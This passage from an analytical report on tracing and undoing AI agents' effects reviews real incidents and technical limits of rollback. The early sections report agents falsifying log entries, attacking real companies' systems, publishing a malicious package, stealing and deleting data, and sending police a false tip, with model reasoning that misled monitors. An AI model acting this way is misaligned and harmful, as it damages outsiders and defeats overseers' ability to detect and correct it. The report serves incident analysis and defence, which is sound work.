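The falsified entries showed a different command from the one that had run. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs or different attempts.

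METR also found no case of an agent successfully altering or deleting records afterwards, but couldn't rule this out. Agents had administrator access to the package service by 19 July, and OpenAI made METR's copy of the messages after that.

The first cleanup had also removed some of the evidence. OpenAI told METR that switching to the new service on 6 July erased the messages on the earlier board. OpenAI had preserved the old service's storage, but METR saw only one transcript from before the switch.

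Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so reading everything was impractical. The researchers relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models they were investigating. These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, but they missed a large amount of data for one chart and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR tried to check their work by hand but still had to rely on much of it.

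OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, so METR didn't examine the notes from May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems or the second cleanup. OpenAI separately hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

### Anthropic's old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. By 24 July, Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments, which a partner company had built, connected to the internet.

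The incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500. Anthropic had stored the evidence for up to three months without noticing it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

That first review also missed some transcripts. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for runs that might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked a set that did. Staff noticed this in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, so the record had existed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched far more widely.

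| Search | Transcripts | Incidents found |
|---|---|---|
| From 23 July | 141,006 | Three |
| In August | The set that the first search missed | One more |
| Afterwards | About 481 million | The same four, and no others as severe |

The last search had two stages. The first scanned transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. In the second, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. The result is reassuring, but the search would have missed any internet access that didn't leave such signs.

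On 27 July, Anthropic tried to notify the three organisations in the original incidents. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything. It has since notified all affected parties, including those in the fourth incident.

In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, long before Anthropic knew about it. By then 15 real systems had installed and run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. Removing the package from PyPI prevented new downloads but didn't undo what it had done on those 15 systems or secure the exposed credentials.

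In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched a fictional target. Anthropic reported in July that the model extracted credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of production data. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A transcript might contain only some of the deleted records, or none, so the company would probably need its own backup to restore them.

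Anthropic also changed its explanation of why the models did this. In July it said the models had believed they were in a simulation, basing this on repeated statements in their written reasoning. Anthropic later concluded that this reasoning was biased and that it had inferred too much from it. The same reasoning could also mislead monitoring software. New monitors that read transcripts would have missed the PyPI incident because of the model's arguments that nothing real was at risk. An investigator looking for effects should therefore give more weight to the commands in a transcript than to the model's account of them.

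### The false police tip

In another incident, which involved no break-in, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip claiming to have seen somebody matching the description, though the page contained no description. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

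Anthropic found the tip in its test logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police made the tip public on 9 October and criticised the company for taking two months to report it.

The tip had entered police records, but a spam filter caught it and nobody passed it on for investigation. Anthropic's log contained the exact text, but only the police could establish what had happened to the tip. If a detective had interviewed people because of it, correcting the record two months later would not have undone the interviews.

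A search for break-ins could easily miss a case like this, because the form is open to anyone and the model didn't have to get past any security. To find it, a reviewer has to read what the model wrote and judge whether submitting it was appropriate. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can catch this kind of behaviour.

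### How long it took to notice

The table counts from the first known action in each case to the point at which the organisation running the agents recognised it.

| Case | First action | Recognised | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | An alert about unusual traffic |
| OpenAI's package service, persistent account | 26 June | 5 July | An outage |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced |
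| Anthropic, first three incidents | April | 24 July | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Gathering transcripts for METR |
| Anthropic, police tip | 18 July | 28 September | Test logs |

With the transcripts, investigators could usually find incidents quickly once they knew what to look for. Anthropic identified its first three within a day or so of starting. Most of the delay came earlier, when the records existed but nobody was checking them for this kind of behaviour. Reading more of the records sooner would have helped more than additional logging.

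Transcripts were less useful for tracing effects on outsiders. They can show that an agent uploaded a package or sent a message, and sometimes the response it received. Investigators need other people's records to find out who else installed the package, whether a recipient acted on the message, or whether a stolen file still exists. The outsiders also had to do much of the cleanup themselves. In Anthropic's case, the two organisations it first reached couldn't have started earlier because they didn't know they had been attacked.

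The conditions in these incidents were mostly unusual. Agents in the cybersecurity tests had instructions to attack something, some of the tasks were impossible, and the developers had switched off safeguards that their products normally include. In one of its experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its ordinary products made models more than 100 times less likely to attack the test infrastructure.

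Investigators mostly had better conditions for tracing than an ordinary company could expect. The developers had kept detailed transcripts, often including the models' reasoning, and had specialists to study them. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits on its investigation alone. A company whose agent misfiles invoices will probably have a shorter log and nobody assigned to read it.

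## Limits on complete tracking and reversal

The agents in those incidents could reach other people's systems, so no single organisation could list and reverse everything they did. An operator who isolates an agent from outside systems can trace and undo much more of what it does.

### The closed system

Suppose the company rehearses its migration. The agent's tools run in a container that holds copies of both databases and has no network connection. Before the rehearsal, the company saves the container's files, running programs and memory on a machine the agent can't reach. During the rehearsal, a recorder logs every change. Afterwards, the company stops everything in the container and restores the saved state.

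This reverses every effect inside the container, whether or not anybody noticed it. Nothing got out, so nothing else needs reversing. The company needs the recorder only to list what the agent did. The result depends on several assumptions.

| Assumption | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| Every change passes through the recorder | The company can still restore the container, but its list of changes has gaps |
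| The saved state is complete | Whatever the company didn't save stays changed |
| The agent can't reach the saved state | The agent can delete or alter it |
| Nothing leaves the container | Emails, payments and copied data remain outside |
| Nobody else works in the container | The restore erases their work too |
| Everything has stopped before the restore | A pending write can change the restored state |

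Common ways of saving state are incomplete. Zhou and colleagues point out that a Git repository lacks uncommitted files, a disk snapshot lacks running programs, and a saved process lacks its files.

Keeping everything inside the closed system is also hard. If the model runs on a provider's servers, every record the agent reads goes there as part of the conversation. The company would have to run the model itself or treat the provider as part of the system.

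In theory, a closed computer can even undo its work without a saved copy of its starting state. An ordinary program destroys information whenever it overwrites a value. Bennett (1973) proved in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* that a computer can avoid this by recording a history of its steps. It copies the result elsewhere, then runs every step backwards until the history is blank. A job with a million steps and 100 units of working memory would need about a million units of history. Working in segments could reduce this to about 20,000 units, but the computer would have to perform each step twice forwards and twice backwards.

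Bennett's machine copies its result before running backwards, because running backwards turns the original back into the input. Similarly, if the company's rehearsal produces a script worth keeping, somebody has to take the script out of the container, and restoring the container won't reverse anything the script does afterwards.

Complete recording is affordable on a single machine. *Eidetic Systems* (Devecsery, Chow and colleagues, 2014) describes Arnold, a system that can reproduce any past state of a workstation's programs and files. Arnold saves unpredictable inputs, such as keystrokes and network data, and recalculates the rest by rerunning the programs. After several weeks of use, the researchers estimated that a 4 TB disk, which then cost about $150, would hold at least four years of records. Arnold slowed almost all the workloads they measured by less than 8%.

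Arnold also lets an investigator limit the dependence explosion somewhat by choosing how strictly to define influence in each query. Suppose a script reads a customer's country and uses it to choose between two email templates. The country didn't influence the email if she counts only copied data, but it did if she also counts data that determined which instructions ran.

### The world without the agent

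Outside a closed system, determining an agent's effects requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the agent. An investigator can inspect the current customer records, for example, but can't observe what they would contain if the agent had never acted.

An investigator can sometimes test what would have happened under different conditions by replaying the runs. Casheekar and Tangirala did this for pairs of runs in which a delayed write carried over from the first run to the second. When they replayed the pairs without the write, or in the opposite order, the first run never affected the second. They could draw a firm conclusion because they had fixed every tool call and controlled the service.

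A recording of what happened is less useful for working out what would have happened without the agent. The Arnold system replays a program by giving it the inputs it originally received, but some of those inputs would have been different without the agent. If the agent's email led a customer to phone for half an hour, a recording doesn't show what the clerk who answered would otherwise have done in that time.

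The comparison can also give the wrong answer when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose a database locks a customer's account if anyone flags it for fraud, and both the agent and a clerk flag the same account by mistake.

| Agent flags the account | Clerk flags the account | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Locked (what happened) |
| No | Yes | Locked |
| Yes | No | Locked |
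| No | No | Open |

The account would still be locked without the agent, so the comparison shows that the agent had no effect on the lock. The same reasoning leads to the conclusion that the clerk had no effect on it either.

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, give a definition of actual causation that handles such cases. Roughly, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

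1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some setting of the other circumstances in which the outcome depends on the event. Changing the circumstances to that setting must not prevent the outcome while the event still occurs.
3. The event includes nothing unnecessary. Lighting a match can cause a fire, but "lighting a match and sneezing" doesn't count as the cause.

If the clerk had not flagged the account, it would be locked with the agent's flag and open without it, so the agent's flag is an actual cause of the lock. The clerk's flag is also an actual cause, for the same reason. An administrator needs to know about both, because if she removes only the clerk's flag, the account will stay locked.

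Applying this definition takes judgment, because the investigator has to choose which variables to include and how they affect one another. Halpern and Pearl accept that two similar models can give different answers. They consider this an advantage, because people can then argue about which model better represents the situation. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011), Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that judgments of actual causation are subjective. The definition has also changed over time, most explicitly in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015).

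A more serious limitation for tracing is that the definition assumes the investigator already knows all the relevant facts. She can use it to help decide whether the agent caused a change she has found, but not to find changes. If her model treats the nightly job as part of the background, she can't use it to identify the job as a cause of anything.

### Effects that spread without end

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, observe that every action, and every failure to act, changes the future. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly for that reason, and his vote decides a very close election.

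A list of everything that differs because of the AI would have to include Alice's whole term in office. Armstrong and Levinstein think the breakfast should nevertheless count as having a low impact, since many other trivial events could have swung such a close election. They suggest describing the world with a huge number of chosen variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their measures of impact is

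$$R = \max_w \big| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \big|$$

Here $X$ means that somebody switched the AI on, $\neg X$ means that nobody did, and $V_w$ is the set of values the variables have in a possible world $w$. The probabilities are forecasts, so an effect that nobody could have predicted barely changes them.

The measured impact of an AI's actions depends on which variables are chosen. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, relay an argument about an AI that slightly unbalances the Earth and so alters the planets' orbits over a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison, so someone has to decide that lives matter more than orbits.

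A company makes the same kind of decision when it lists a customer's changed address but ignores that the agent delayed other programs by a fraction of a second. However, if an effect has already done harm, the fact that it was unpredictable is a poor reason to ignore it. If one of the 40 emails went to an address that now belongs to a stranger, who used the email to defraud the customer, the company should help her even though nobody could have foreseen the fraud.

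### Channels that nobody designed

An effect can also be important and still escape every log. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who lets somebody else's program process confidential data and wants to prevent it from passing the data to its owner. He described three kinds of channel through which the data could leak:

- **Storage**, such as a temporary file that the owner can read. If the system prevents two programs from using a file at once, a program can even signal a 1 by keeping the file open and a 0 by closing it.
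- **Legitimate channels**, such as the bill for the program's services. A bill that could be for any of 1,024 amounts can carry 10 bits of information.
- **Covert channels**, which nobody intended for communication. A program can vary how hard it works the processor, and another program can detect the changes in speed.

Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. For example, agents found a second way to run a message board in OpenAI's rebuilt package service. Lampson also noted that a customer who gets wrong results has evidence of a problem, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign.

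The customer can block a known channel by controlling what goes into it, for instance by fixing the bill in advance, as companies do with purchase orders. Covert channels are harder to block because the operating system might have to slow programs down or generate false disk activity to hide the signal. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing storage and legitimate channels has little effect on efficiency, but closing covert channels reduces performance unreasonably.

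Lampson's easier alternative is to limit how fast a covert channel can carry data. At one bit per second, leaking 10,000 customer records of 100 bytes each would take about 93 days. Leaking a 256-bit secret key would take just over four minutes, so the limit protects large collections of data much better than it protects keys.

These channels matter mainly when an agent is trying to hide something or is following an attacker's instructions. An agent that misfiles invoices by mistake has no reason to encode their contents in the processor's workload.

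### Predicting what a program will do

Suppose an administrator finds a program that the agent left behind and wants to know whether it will ever delete a file. No procedure can answer that question correctly for every possible program.

Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program will ever delete a file. For any program $P$, someone could write a new program that simulates $P$, without letting it touch real files, and deletes a file once $P$ finishes. The checker's answer about the new program would also settle whether $P$ ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide that for every program, so the checker can't exist.

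In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) proved a far more general result, which applies to any property of what programs compute unless every program has it or none does.

The theorem rules out only a procedure that works for all programs. An administrator can often read a short script like `copy.sh` and work out what it does, and automatic checkers are still useful if they are allowed to answer "possibly" sometimes. The theorem also applies strictly to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real server has a finite number of states, but far too many for anyone to check them all.

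More importantly, the administrator often doesn't need a prediction. Lampson pointed out that confinement is a constraint somebody can impose on a program while it runs, rather than a property of the program. If she deletes every copy of the program she can find, those copies can't run again. If she keeps one but blocks its access to the files, it can't delete them, whatever its code contains. Neither step affects a copy on somebody else's computer.

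### What people have learned

Nobody can remove a message from a customer's memory. Even Arnold's records become unreliable when information passes through a person. To infer whether a user has passed something on, Arnold compares the text she typed with the text on her screen at about the same time. Devecsery and colleagues acknowledge that this method produces false matches and misses real ones. If she reads an address on the screen and tells a friend over lunch, Arnold has no typed text to compare.

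Waghmare and Sufi let a company move many tools to a less severe class, but never a tool that discloses information to outsiders, because a backup restores only the company's own state.

A company can sometimes show that nobody read the information an agent exposed. If an agent put customer records in a public folder for ten minutes, and a complete access log contains no reads from that time, the company may only need to close the folder. It can also make some information useless, for instance by changing a door code. When it can do neither, it may be able to limit the harm by asking recipients to keep the information confidential, but it has to trust them to do so.

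Lost time cannot be recovered either. *Revisable by Design* treats the time and computing an agent has used as sunk costs and leaves them out of its definition of rollback. That makes sense when an agent is deciding what to do next, but customers who spent a day without a working booking system may still want compensation.

### Undoing is another action

Undoing an agent's action can have unintended results. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the agent created a table with automatically numbered rows in a SQLite database. Deleting the table left behind an empty internal table that SQLite had created to track the numbers. That residue is harmless, but an undo can also erase work someone did later.

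Reversing an agent's action becomes riskier with time. Naiff and Goel warn that undoing an old change can do severe harm because other people may have relied on it. For example, if an agent moved a customer's appointment yesterday, the company can probably move it back. But three months later, the customer has already come at the new time, and changing the record would make it wrong.

In principle, each undo has effects that could also need undoing. This usually doesn't matter because the effects get smaller each time. For example, deleting an access key adds a line to a log, which nobody needs to reverse. But with messages, the effects can stay just as large. If an agent sends corrections to 40 emails and the corrections are wrong, it would need to send 40 more.

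Complete tracking and exact restoration also conflict. The log of an agent's actions exists only because the agent acted, so restoring everything to its earlier state would mean deleting the log. Bennett's machine is designed so that its history is blank when it finishes running backwards. A company should therefore exclude the log from what it restores and accept it as a permanent effect of using the agent.

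### How small gaps add up

Even where none of these obstacles applies, a long list is hard to complete. Suppose an agent has 200 effects and a recorder catches each one with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that the list is complete is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

or about 13%. On average, two effects are missing.

| Chance of recording each effect | Chance of a complete list | Average number missing |
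|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13% | 2 |
| 99.9% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 99.99% | 98% | 0.02 |

For a 95% chance of listing all 200 effects, the recorder could miss only about one in 3,900. If it records each effect 99% of the time and the company reverses each recorded effect 99% of the time, the chance of recording and reversing all 200 is $0.99^{400}$, or less than 2%.

Real recorders don't miss effects independently, and this can change the result a great deal. A recorder that produces a complete list in 99% of runs and nothing in the rest also catches 99% of effects on average. An operator might well prefer this recorder, because a total failure is much easier to notice than two missing entries.

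A second recorder with the same 1% miss rate would raise the chance of a complete list from 13% to 98% if its misses were independent of the first one's. In practice, the two would probably miss some of the same kinds of actions, so the chance would be lower than 98%.

Completeness also matters more for some effects than for others. If only five of the 200 effects, such as keys and scheduled jobs, can still change something, a recorder that catches each effect 99% of the time has about a 95% chance of catching all five. The company can check for those separately and worry less about an unrecorded temporary file. It can also rebuild the whole machine from a sound copy, as in the closed system, so that it doesn't depend on the list.

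### Impossible, expensive or missing

Some of these limits would remain however much a company spent, but others depend on cost or on what services currently offer.

| Task | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Observing what would have happened without the agent | Impossible in an open system | Nobody can rerun customers and other companies |
| Listing every consequence | Impossible without a limit on what counts | Effects lead to further effects |
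| Predicting the behaviour of every possible program | Impossible for any general procedure | Rice's theorem |
| Making a person forget | Impossible by any means a company could use | People keep what they have learned |
| Closing every covert channel | Very expensive, with no proof that the list of channels is complete | Programs share processors, disks and other resources |
| Recording everything on one workstation | Affordable | Arnold did this in 2014 |
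| Following an effect through a supplier's systems | Often missing | The supplier would have to keep and share records |
| Reversing a change at a supplier | Often missing | The supplier would have to offer a way to do it |

Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agents that keep state between sessions and found that only 27 provided any form of rollback. These include systems that can only revert a fact in the agent's own memory. Even fewer could reverse an outside effect, such as a payment.

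Ding and colleagues trace part of the problem to software that doesn't save the information needed to undo an action later, such as an airline's confirmation number. Saving the number takes almost no effort when the airline returns it.
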